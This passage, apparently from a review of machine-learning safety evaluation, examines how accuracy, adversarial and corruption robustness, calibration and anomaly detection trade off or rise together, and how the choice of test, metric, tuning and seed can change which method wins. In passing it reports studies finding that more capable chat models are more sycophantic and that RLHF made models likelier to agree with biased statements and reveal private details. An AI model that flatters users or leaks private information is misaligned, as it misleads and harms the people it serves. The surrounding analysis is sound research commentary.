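Hesse and colleagues take the positive correlation as evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, as Yang and colleagues argued, rather than in conflict, as Tsipras and colleagues proposed. The correlation is weak evidence for this because most of the 326 networks are far from robust. Nearly all those without adversarial training fall below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits how robust a classifier can be when its accuracy is close to the maximum, and one can infer little from small differences among fragile networks about the best combination of accuracy and robustness that a network could reach.

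A large trade-off also appeared with a modern training recipe called A1, which combines 600 passes through the data with augmentation and a newer optimiser. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard networks with versions trained using A1. Adversarial robustness rose from 0.12 to 0.47, but robustness to corruptions fell from 0.50 to 0.06. They suggest that long training moves the decision boundaries away from the pictures while fitting the network too closely to ordinary photographs. At 0.06, the networks fail on almost every corrupted picture, which is surprising for a recipe that includes augmentation. It would be worth checking how the evaluation prepared the pictures before drawing conclusions from this number.

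### When data and scale lift everything

Measures can rise together without directly affecting each other. If some models are trained on more data than others, and more data improves both accuracy and robustness, then the two will correlate across models. Statisticians call the amount of data a confounder here because it influences both measures. Raising accuracy in another way may not improve robustness.

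Hesse and colleagues provide evidence that most of these measures improve together. They compared 16 transformers trained on ordinary ImageNet with 16 trained on ImageNet-21k. Accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.84, robustness to corruptions from 0.69 to 0.75 and robustness to other domains from 0.61 to 0.69, while calibration error fell from 0.0046 to 0.0027. Adversarial robustness fell from 0.21 to 0.17, though the statistical evidence for that drop is weak. Transformers with more parameters also tended to do better on all the other dimensions.

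In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how far progress on safety tests merely follows general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. For image classifiers, they measured capability by ImageNet accuracy and correlated it with calibration across 44 standard networks.

The answer depended on the metric. RMS calibration error had a correlation of only 15% with accuracy. The Brier score, which many researchers also use to judge calibration, had a correlation of 98.5%. For one picture and $K$ classes, it is

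$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better.

A two-class network that always has a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its average Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. Another perfectly calibrated two-class network, with a constant confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 90%, gets 0.09, and the difference comes entirely from accuracy. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score suitable for comparing calibration techniques on a single network, where accuracy stays much the same, but highly misleading for comparing different networks.

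Plain mCE also partly reflects clean accuracy. The robustness ratios of Corso and colleagues and of Hesse and colleagues reduce this influence.

Ren and colleagues applied the same idea to language models. They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighting the tests so that the models differed as much as possible. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and various safety tests across 26 chat models. Pairs of general capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so they treated a similar value for a safety test as a warning sign, and anything below 40% as low.

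The correlation with model capability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether it recognises everyday moral considerations. The correlation was low for most tests of social bias. For sycophancy, the tendency to repeat the answer a user prefers, it was −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

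These figures can show that a safety test ranked existing models much as a capability test would, but they don't rule out a training method that improves one score without the other. Adversarial robustness rises with accuracy across the ImageNet networks, for example, yet adversarial training raises robustness and lowers accuracy. A high correlation is a good reason to ask for a matched comparison before crediting a method with progress on safety, but it isn't enough reason to dismiss the test.

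### What pre-training does to the profile

Pre-training seems a likely way to improve many measures at once, and Hesse and colleagues compared three ways of using it. Two start with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing parts. In linear probing, the trainer then keeps the learned representation fixed and trains only the read-out on ImageNet labels. In full fine-tuning, the trainer updates all the layers. The third uses vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with text. They classify a picture by finding the class name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet labels.

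Each cell gives the average for ordinary supervised networks, followed by the average for the alternative:

| Alternative | Networks | Accuracy | Attacks | Corruptions | Other domains | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 13 | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.66 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.59 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Full fine-tuning | 25 | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
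| Vision-language model | 24 | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

Self-supervised pre-training followed by full fine-tuning improves accuracy, all three kinds of robustness, class balance and object focus. Calibration error is higher, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Linear probing nearly reverses this pattern, improving calibration but lowering accuracy and halving adversarial robustness. The effect of self-supervised pre-training on safety measures therefore depends on which of the two methods follows it.

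The two rows don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because they contain different pre-trained networks. Several of the linear-probed networks come from the DINO family, while many of the fine-tuned ones are newer designs. Pre-training also often uses far more images than the supervised networks were trained on, which Hesse and colleagues give as a probable reason for the gains.

Vision-language models have the most uneven profile. Their robustness to other domains is 1.00, so on average they are as accurate on sketches and silhouettes as on ImageNet photographs. Their raw accuracy on other domains is also high, so the ratio isn't just a result of dividing by their low ImageNet accuracy of 0.74. They take 14 of the top 15 places for raw accuracy on other domains, and the best reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best other network. Since some of those other networks also learned from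 very large collections, Hesse and colleagues think the advantage comes partly from the language training.

Vision-language models have almost eight times the calibration error of their supervised counterparts. Temperature scaling could remove much of this error if it comes mostly from the models being too confident or not confident enough overall.

Corso and colleagues found a more favourable result for calibration. They fine-tuned networks after four kinds of pre-training, including ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, and all four substantially improved robustness to shift, calibration and anomaly detection on iWildCam. Their calibration score includes changed pictures as well as ordinary ones, while Hesse and colleagues measured calibration only on ordinary ImageNet pictures. A network that stays accurate on changed pictures can stay confident about them and still be well calibrated,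 so greater robustness could improve the calibration score in Corso and colleagues' study but not in Hesse and colleagues'.

### One training method and five measures of trust

Matched comparisons also exist for language models. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They measured four models with 1.4 to about 7 billion parameters before and after RLHF, so for each model, both measurements shared the same starting model and original training data.

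The training had two stages. First, each model learned to imitate about 100,000 preferred answers. Then it learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, by one of two methods. In PPO, a separate model scores the answers and the language model learns to get higher scores. DPO adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Averaged over the four models and both methods, the results were:

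| Measure | Test | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | recognising 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | completing provocative sentences | negligible |
| Stereotypical bias | agreeing with 1,152 biased statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 25% worse |
| Privacy | revealing details the user asked to keep private | 12% worse |

The percentages are relative changes. For machine ethics, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO.

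Li and colleagues measured the model after each stage of training, which showed where the changes arose. Most of the increase in bias and loss of truthfulness came from imitating preferred answers, while the loss of privacy came mainly from training on comparisons between answers. They suspect that training on people's general preferences rewards agreement and compliance, making the model more likely to agree with a biased statement or reveal a private detail.

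Scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA both follow capability closely in the comparison by Ren and colleagues, but they moved in opposite directions in the study by Li and colleagues. Accuracy and adversarial robustness on ImageNet show the same pattern. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because Li and colleagues used only part of ETHICS and much smaller models than some of those Ren and colleagues used. Li and colleagues expect similar trends in larger models but did not test any.

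Ethics and bias scores may move in opposite directions because the models have become more likely to say "yes", rather than because the two values conflict. In the ethics test, the model has to say whether an action violates human morality, and every action in the test does. In the bias test, the model has to say whether it agrees with a biased statement. A model that always said "yes" would therefore get a perfect score on ethics and the worst possible score on bias. Adding harmless actions to the ethics test would show whether the models had become better at telling right from wrong or just more likely to say "yes". This tendency can't explain the drop on TruthfulQA, though, where the model has to choose among four or five answers.

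## How the choice of test decides which method wins

Like the ethics test for language models, tests of image classifiers can mislead, because each one is a proxy for a broader property. Hesse and colleagues describe their tests this way and warn that other tests of the same properties might lead to different conclusions. For each of the five safety measures, the published results include a method that does well on one test of that measure and badly on another.

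### CutMix and two tests of anomaly detection

*CutMix* (2019), which introduced the method, concluded that it improves a classifier's robustness and uncertainty estimates. The same six researchers (Chun and colleagues) then found that CutMix reduced the anomaly detection error on CIFAR-100 from 18.05% to 10.95%, the lowest of their 22 networks. In the PixMix comparison, also on CIFAR-100, anomaly detection was worse with CutMix than with standard training (an AUROC of 74.4 versus 77.7).

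The two experiments differ in several ways:

| | Chun and colleagues | PixMix comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Network | PyramidNet-200 | Wide ResNet with 40 layers |
| Passes through the training data | 300 | 100 |
| Clean error of the baseline | 16.45 | 21.3 |
| Anomalies | Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, each both cropped and resized; iSUN; Gaussian and uniform noise | Gaussian and Rademacher noise, blobs, textures, house numbers, LSUN, Places69 |
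| Metric | detection error at each method's best threshold | AUROC |

LSUN, iSUN and Places69 are collections of scenes. In Rademacher noise, every value is either −1 or 1.

Any of these differences could explain the reversal, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which one does. In principle, a change of metric alone would be enough. Detection error is usually the average of the share of anomalies missed and the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged. Suppose detector A ranks 80% of anomalies above every ordinary picture and the other 20% below all of them. Its best threshold misses 20% of anomalies and flags no ordinary pictures, so its detection error is 10% and its AUROC is 80%. Detector B ranks half of the anomalies above every ordinary picture and the other half above 70% of them. Its best threshold catches every anomaly but flags 30% of ordinary pictures. B's detection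 error is 15%, which is worse than A's, but its AUROC is 85%, which is better.

Training details also matter. When Chun and colleagues combined CutMix with ShakeDrop, the detection error on the same test was 19.82%, slightly worse than the baseline. Finding the cause of the disagreement would require changing one thing at a time, for example by running both sets of networks on both sets of anomalies.

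### Noise and blobs in an average

A published AUROC is often an average over several sources of anomalies, each with equal weight. In one experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues list the sources separately. They took a ResNet-18, a small network already trained to classify scenes from the Places365 collection, and trained it for ten more passes with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure. These are the AUROC values:

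| Anomalies | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Average without the first three | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

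PixMix scores 100 on all three synthetic sources, which account for 84% of its total gain over the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from the seven-source average that PixMix nearly matches Outlier Exposure, but without the synthetic sources it trails by 6.9 points instead of 1.6. The gap is widest on ImageNet pictures, at 15 points. On Places69, neither method improves much on the baseline, probably because those pictures are also scenes and look much like the training data.

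The AUPR ranking reverses when the synthetic sources are removed. PixMix leads 76.2 to 66.9 on all seven sources but trails 58.4 to 67.6 on the four that remain. The synthetic sources carry 43% of the weight in the published average, and PixMix leads on AUPR whenever they carry more than about 21%. For it to lead on AUROC, they would need to carry about 56%.

Dropping the synthetic sources isn't necessarily fairer. A broken camera can produce something like pure noise, and the baseline does worse than chance on two of the three sources, so detecting them is a real improvement. The average doesn't suit every user especially well, because one who expects broken sensors should give the synthetic sources weight, while one who expects unfamiliar objects should look mainly at the ImageNet row.

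### Mixup on consistency and calibration

Mixup makes predictions steadier by one metric and less steady by another. In the PixMix comparison on CIFAR-100, it lowered the flip rate from 10.7 to 9.5, so the top prediction changed less often. But mT5D, which compares the five most probable classes from frame to frame, rose from 2.7 to 3.0. The same happened on CIFAR-10. A system that shows only its top prediction would benefit from Mixup here, but one that shows a short list of candidates might not.

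Mixup's effect on calibration depends on the pictures. These are the RMS calibration errors on ImageNet, with Mixup's place among the eight main methods:

| Pictures | Baseline | Mixup | Mixup's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 5.6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 12.0 | 7.3 | 3 |
| A second set of corruptions | 20.7 | 13.2 | 2 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 19.7 | 44.6 | 8 |

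Someone who tested calibration only on corrupted pictures would recommend Mixup, but would reject it after testing only on renditions such as paintings and toys. CutMix, the other method in the table that blends labels, shows the same pattern, with a calibration error of 9.1 on ImageNet-C and 43.5 on renditions.

The jump to more than 40 is surprisingly large, and part of it could come from how the tester computes confidence. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Suppose a network gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.30 and all 200 classes together 0.40. Its confidence is 0.30 if the tester keeps the original probabilities, and 0.75 if the tester rescales the 200 probabilities to add up to 1. Mixup's label blending could make a network more sensitive to this choice by spreading probability over more classes. It would be worth trying both calculations before concluding that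 Mixup is badly calibrated on renditions.

### When training resembles the test

Designers of augmentations usually leave out the exact corruptions in the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution isn't enough. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained networks on overlaid, altered copies of each picture and tested them on motion blur. Geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot, while colour changes didn't help. None of the networks had trained on motion blur, but overlaid shifted copies look much like it.

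To measure this resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network with standard training and recorded how a transformation $t$ changes its representation $h(x)$ on average:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(t(x)) - h(x)\right]$$

They then drew 100,000 random examples $a$ of an augmentation and took the distance from the closest one to the average example of a corruption $c$:

$$d = \min_a \left\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\|$$

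They used the distance to the closest example rather than an average distance because a network can learn from rare cases, which barely change an average. When they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it.

Mintun and colleagues calculated the distance between augmentations and corruptions for 512 augmentation schemes, one for every subset of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions that resembled their training augmentations. Brightness was an exception.

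They also built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar. From 30 new corruptions, they chose the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that a standard network would have about the same error on both tests. They fixed this procedure before looking at results for any augmentation. These are the plain error rates for networks they trained themselves:

| Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | Gain over baseline, old test | Gain over baseline, new test |
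|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| SIN | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of each training picture, almost ties with AugMix on the old test but is the weakest of the four augmentations on the new one. AutoAugment moves from last to second. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop on the new test, so it isn't harder in general. The new ranking also depends heavily on two of the test's ten corruptions. Without them, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have been almost level with the baseline.

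In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, PixMix lowered the error on ImageNet-C-bar from 61.0% to 44.3%, while the next-best method, Mixup, reached 55.0%. This suggests that PixMix's robustness generalises, but about 60% of the gain comes from three corruptions (plasma, concentric sine waves and single-frequency noise). All three cover the picture with a pattern, and PixMix trains networks to ignore patterns such as fractals. Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, but these can still resemble the training pictures of a later method. Without the three corruptions, PixMix's gain shrinks from 16.7 points to 9.4, though it still beats Mixup by more than 4 points. The resemblance may therefore have inflated PixMix's lead, but PixMix would probably lead without it.

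Real shifts can differ from one another in the same way. Corso and colleagues compared accuracy under two real shifts and on one synthetic corruption test. Ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy under a shift better than accuracy under another shift did.

A gain that depends on the training augmentations resembling the test corruptions is still useful to someone whose pictures have the same defects as the test. For unknown defects, Mintun and colleagues recommend treating the corruptions as data. ImageNet-C has only 15 types, so a designer who tunes a method on it should keep a separate group of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. Mintun and colleagues also found that augmentations with a broad range of distortions, such as AugMix, generalised better than narrow ones.

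### One attack step or twenty

The strength of an adversarial attack can also decide which method wins. Chun and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every colour value once by the full budget:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L\right)$$

FGSM is fast but easy to evade, even by accident. Suppose the loss rises as one colour value increases by up to 3/255, then falls. With a budget of 8/255, FGSM jumps past the peak and may find no error. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop near the peak.

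With FGSM and a budget of 8/255, Mixup cut the CIFAR-100 error from 84.2% to 63.9%. In the PixMix comparison, which used 20 PGD steps and a budget of only 2/255, Mixup raised the error from 96.8% to 97.4%. These two results also come from different networks, but both groups trained a ResNet-50 with CutMix on ImageNet. Under FGSM, CutMix lowered the error from 91.9% to 69.0%. Under PGD, every ImageNet network in the PixMix comparison had zero accuracy, despite the smaller budget. The apparent robustness to FGSM would therefore be of little use against an attacker who can take more steps.

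AutoAttack, the standard attack on RobustBench, reduces the risk of overestimating a network's robustness by testing it with a weak attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, fixed the settings of its four attacks for all data sets and networks, so a tester can't weaken them by tuning them badly. They chose attacks that work differently because some fail badly on certain networks, but in their tests at least one always worked well. Different attacks can also break different images. If two attacks each break 50 of 100 images, and 30 of those are the same, robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 30% against both.

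Even AutoAttack's result is only an upper limit on robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with one found by an automatic search over the same attacks.

On CIFAR-100, PixMix lowered the PGD error from 96.8% to 92.9%, so accuracy under attack more than doubled, from 3.2% to 7.1%. But an attacker limited to small changes still succeeds on about 93 of 100 pictures, and a stronger attack might remove PixMix's advantage entirely. PixMix would then no longer improve all five measures. It would still dominate the baseline, because it would tie on this measure and be better on the other four.

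### The A1 recipe under AutoAttack

Hesse and colleagues provide a more striking example. In their main test, the A1 training recipe raised adversarial robustness almost as much as adversarial training did. They then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack:

| Comparison | Main test | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training → A1 recipe | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.05 |
| Standard → adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.04 → 0.68 |
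| Standard → self-supervised pre-training, full fine-tuning | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

Nearly all of A1's gain disappears under AutoAttack, while the gain from adversarial training remains. The smaller gain from self-supervised pre-training disappears completely.

Part of the explanation may be that the main test takes the geometric mean of the results under FGSM and PGD. A network that keeps 90% of its accuracy under FGSM and 25% under PGD scores $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.25} \approx 0.47$, although an attacker could just use PGD. AutoAttack doesn't average its attacks in this way.

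The two tests probably differ in more than the choice of attacks. Adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack (0.68) than under the main test (0.52), which would be odd if both tests allowed the same changes to the pictures. AutoAttack may have been limited to smaller changes, which would make A1's score of 0.05 even less impressive.

Hesse and colleagues say that nearly all their conclusions about training and architecture stay the same under AutoAttack. The direction of most effects, including A1's, does stay the same, but the size of the effects also matters to anyone choosing a method. They prefer weaker attacks because almost all ordinary networks do so badly under AutoAttack that they are hard to tell apart. That concern is reasonable for studying small differences between ordinary networks. But a weaker attack may separate networks by how well they evade that particular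 attack, so a user who expects a real attacker should rely on AutoAttack.

### What a user can change after training

Temperature scaling can change a network's calibration a lot without retraining. It doesn't change the predicted classes, so clean error, corruption error and flip rate stay the same.

Temperature scaling can reverse a calibration ranking. Suppose network A is 10 points too confident on nearly all its predictions, while network B is 6 points too confident on predictions near 0.9 and 6 points too cautious on predictions near 0.6. Before scaling, B has the lower calibration error, 6% against 10%. A single temperature can remove most of A's error, but raising B's temperature would lower its confidence everywhere and widen the gap near 0.6. A is therefore likely to be better calibrated after scaling.

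If users will use the network without adjusting it, methods should be compared before temperature scaling. If users will fit a temperature, the experimenter should fit one for every network, including the baseline, on the same held-out pictures. Reporting both results shows whether a training method offers any benefit that a fitted temperature couldn't provide with less computation. For example, label smoothing greatly improved the standard network's calibration in the experiments of Chun and colleagues, but it should be compared with a baseline that has a fitted temperature. Even when calibration is tested on corrupted pictures, the temperature should be fitted on clean ones, since a user rarely has labelled examples of an unexpected defect.

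Temperature can also change anomaly detection if the detector uses softmax probabilities. For example, suppose an ordinary picture has logits 5, 4 and −5, and a foreign one has logits 5, 3.2 and 3.2. At a temperature of 1, the foreign picture has a confidence of 0.75 and the ordinary one 0.73, so the detector ranks them wrongly. At a temperature of 2, the foreign picture has 0.55 and the ordinary one 0.62, so the detector ranks them correctly.

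Changing the detector can have a larger effect. Corso and colleagues describe several alternatives to maximum softmax probability. One uses the largest logit, which keeps information that softmax discards. Logits of 8, 6 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 1, but the largest logit is twice as high. If foreign pictures tend to produce small logits for every class, this detector can detect them even when the probabilities look normal. Another, ODIN, makes a small, deliberate change to the picture before computing the maximum softmax probability.

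Suppose a new training method has an AUROC of 82 with the maximum softmax probability detector and 84 with the largest-logit detector, while the baseline has 78 and 86. The new method wins with the first detector and loses with the second. Comparing its 84 with the baseline's 78 would suggest that the new training adds 6 points, even though the baseline does better when each method uses its best detector.

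To study the effect of training, an experimenter should use the same detector for every method, and preferably report results for several detectors. To choose a complete system, it makes more sense to give each method its best detector. The experimenter should pick that detector from the same candidates for every method, using anomalies that don't appear in the final test.

### Accuracy that remains, or the share that remains

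Dividing accuracy on altered pictures by clean accuracy, as Corso and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues do, can reverse a ranking. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 0.67 |
| B | 70% | 56% | 0.80 |

B has the better ratio because it loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but A gets more pictures right on both tests. A therefore dominates B when the metrics are clean and corrupted accuracy, but neither dominates the other when the ratio replaces corrupted accuracy, so B joins the Pareto front. This replacement can't remove a model from the front. If one model is at least as good as another on clean accuracy and the ratio, it is also at least as good on corrupted accuracy, which is the product of the two.

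The results of Hesse and colleagues show a similar pattern. Adversarial training raised average robustness to other domains, such as sketches, from 0.60 to 0.63, while clean accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Robustness here is the share of clean accuracy that a network keeps, so multiplying the averages gives an accuracy on other domains of roughly 0.49 before adversarial training and 0.47 after. The adversarially trained networks therefore probably got slightly fewer of these pictures right, despite their higher robustness. Models with equal robustness can also differ in accuracy. The vision-language model CLIP-L/14 and the transformer Hiera-B both have a corruption robustness of 0.76, but their accuracy on corrupted images is about 58% and 65% respectively.

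A classifier that answers "cat" to every picture has a perfect ratio of 1. The ratio exceeds 1 when a network is more accurate on the altered pictures than on the ordinary ones, as CLIP-L/14 is on other domains (1.04).

Corso and colleagues describe another way to account for clean accuracy, called effective robustness. The experimenter fits a line through the results of many networks to predict accuracy on changed pictures from clean accuracy, then measures how far a network lies above or below the line. If the line predicts 58% for model A and 40% for model B, and they score 60% and 56%, then A is 2 points above the line and B is 16. This works only where the two accuracies follow a clear line, as they did for the camera-trap and satellite pictures, but the cancer images showed much more scatter.

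Accuracy on altered pictures is usually the better guide for choosing a network to use, because users need correct answers. The ratio and effective robustness are more useful for studying why a network loses accuracy. If a paper reports both clean accuracy and accuracy on altered pictures, readers can calculate the ratio.

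## Tuning, random seeds and the evidence for a win on every measure

A row in a results table can describe a network that nobody has. Suppose an experimenter saves a network at two points during training and tests both, with these invented results (higher is better):

| Network | Accuracy on corrupted pictures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 78 |
| New method after 60 passes | 47 | 82 |
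| New method after 100 passes | 54 | 75 |
| Better value from each column | 54 | 82 |

The last row dominates the baseline, but neither saved network does. Unlike a claim about one safety measure, a claim about several therefore requires all the numbers on each data set to come from the same trained network. Running both saved networks together would create a new system with its own results.

### Techniques that needed a different network for each task

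Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks to classify pictures and also to predict, through a second read-out, whether each picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The loss was the usual classification loss plus half the rotation loss. On CIFAR-10, adding the rotation task raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 72.3% to 76.9%, and accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 from 44.8% to 50.4%.

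These two gains come from different networks. The first network had ordinary training plus rotations and reached 95.5% clean accuracy. It probably has little resistance to attacks, since ordinary training without rotations left 0% accuracy under the same attack. The second had adversarial training plus rotations and reached only 83.5% clean accuracy.

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) trained networks on a downsampled version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.8% to 57.4%, but only when the pre-training included attacks of a particular kind. When they trained with wrong labels, pre-training cut the average error from 28.7% to 15.9%. That experiment used a much narrower network and a different training schedule, so the two gains were not measured on the same network.

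Both papers support the claim that a technique is useful for several purposes, which is weaker than the claim that one network has all the benefits. In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues cite the need for a different variant per task as a reason to look for a single method. They use each method to train a network on clean data, then run all five safety tests on that network.

### Tuning budgets and selection rules

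Many methods have a setting that controls their strength, such as the weight of the second term in TRADES or the maximum number of mixing rounds in PixMix. Each setting produces a different network, so a method's possible results form a curve. If two methods have the same curve but their published results are different points on it, a table comparing them will show a trade-off when only the setting differs.

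The length of training can act as such a setting. In the rotation experiments with wrong labels, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a network that had first learned only to predict rotations. They used held-out CIFAR-10 pictures to choose a number of training passes that would bring accuracy close to that of normal training, then used the same number for CIFAR-100. When all the CIFAR-100 labels were correct, the error was 2.3 points higher than with normal training. More passes would have closed this gap, but would also have made the network fit any wrong labels more closely. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the right balance depends on the application.

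A fair comparison gives every method, including the baseline, the same tuning budget. Suppose someone tries 20 equally good settings of a new method, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the 20 runs will be about 0.56 points above the average by luck alone, while a baseline that ran once gets no such advantage. Retraining the chosen setting with new random seeds removes this advantage, but it doesn't make up for real improvements the baseline might have gained from tuning.

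The budget can be a number of runs or an amount of computing time, and authors should say which. If both methods had the same number of runs, adversarial training would use about ten times as much computing time as ordinary training.

The baseline's settings are also worth tuning. In the pre-training experiments with wrong labels, the baseline trained for 100 passes through the data and the pre-trained network for 10. Hendrycks and colleagues found that training the baseline for longer couldn't match the gain from pre-training, because a network eventually memorises the wrong labels. A baseline that stopped before 100 passes might therefore do better, which would reduce pre-training's measured advantage.

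The experimenter also needs a rule for choosing one setting for all the metrics, and should fix it before seeing any test results. For example, they could consider only settings whose clean error on held-out images is within half a percentage point of the baseline's, and choose the one with the lowest error on held-out corruptions. ImageNet-C has four corruptions for validation, separate from the 15 in the test. Without a fixed rule, an experimenter could keep trying rules until some setting happened to beat the baseline on every metric.

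An author who doesn't want to choose one point on the curve can publish the whole curve, with one network per row. Method A is then at least as good a choice as method B for every user if, for each point on B's curve, A has a point that is at least as good on every measure.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their seed

Even with fixed settings, training depends on a random seed, which determines such things as the network's starting weights and the order of the training pictures. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the seed. They also did 30 fine-tuning runs of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The corruptions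 are at their highest severity.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets have almost the same accuracy on clean pictures, but the standard deviation of their accuracy is 24 times as large on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, which means that many networks fit the ordinary data equally well and training produces one of them more or less arbitrarily.

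A network's clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on corrupted pictures, and its accuracy on one corruption didn't help much in predicting its accuracy on the others. For every such pair of tests, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation included zero. Choosing the seed with the best clean accuracy therefore wouldn't reliably produce a robust network.

This variation also helps to distinguish underspecification from a real conflict between measures. If every accurate network had to be fragile on this data, all 50 networks should be fragile in the same way. Where some seeds give much more robust networks than others at the same clean accuracy, robustness can be improved without losing accuracy.

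The seed can affect calibration too. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect an eye disease in photographs of the retina. They show two whose calibration was nearly identical for each of the four camera types used in training but clearly different for a fifth, new type.

For a comparison of methods, the important quantity is the noise in a difference. If $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and each method has $r$ runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

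$$s\sqrt{2/r}$$

With one run each and pixelation's standard deviation of 2.4 points, the difference between two groups' averages has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so two groups using exactly the same method would differ by more than 3.4 points about a third of the time. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference is 1.5 points. Averages over many corruptions vary less. If the four corruptions in the table vary independently, the ResNets' average over them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 for pixelation alone. Comparing methods on mCE therefore requires fewer seeds than comparing them on one corruption.

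Variation between seeds matters to anyone who plans to train a new network, because they need to know how well the method does on average and how often it does badly. It doesn't matter to someone who downloads a trained network, since they can test that network directly.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies this point to medical imaging. It cites an estimate that in 86% of classification papers, the claim to outperform other methods had more than a 5% probability of being false. The estimate left out seed variation, and such a claim needs more evidence when that variation is included.

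### An unlucky baseline

One method identical to the baseline has only a 1 in 32 chance of beating it on five independent metrics. But if someone tests 20 such methods, each with its own baseline run, the chance that at least one of them wins on everything is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^{20} \approx 0.47$$

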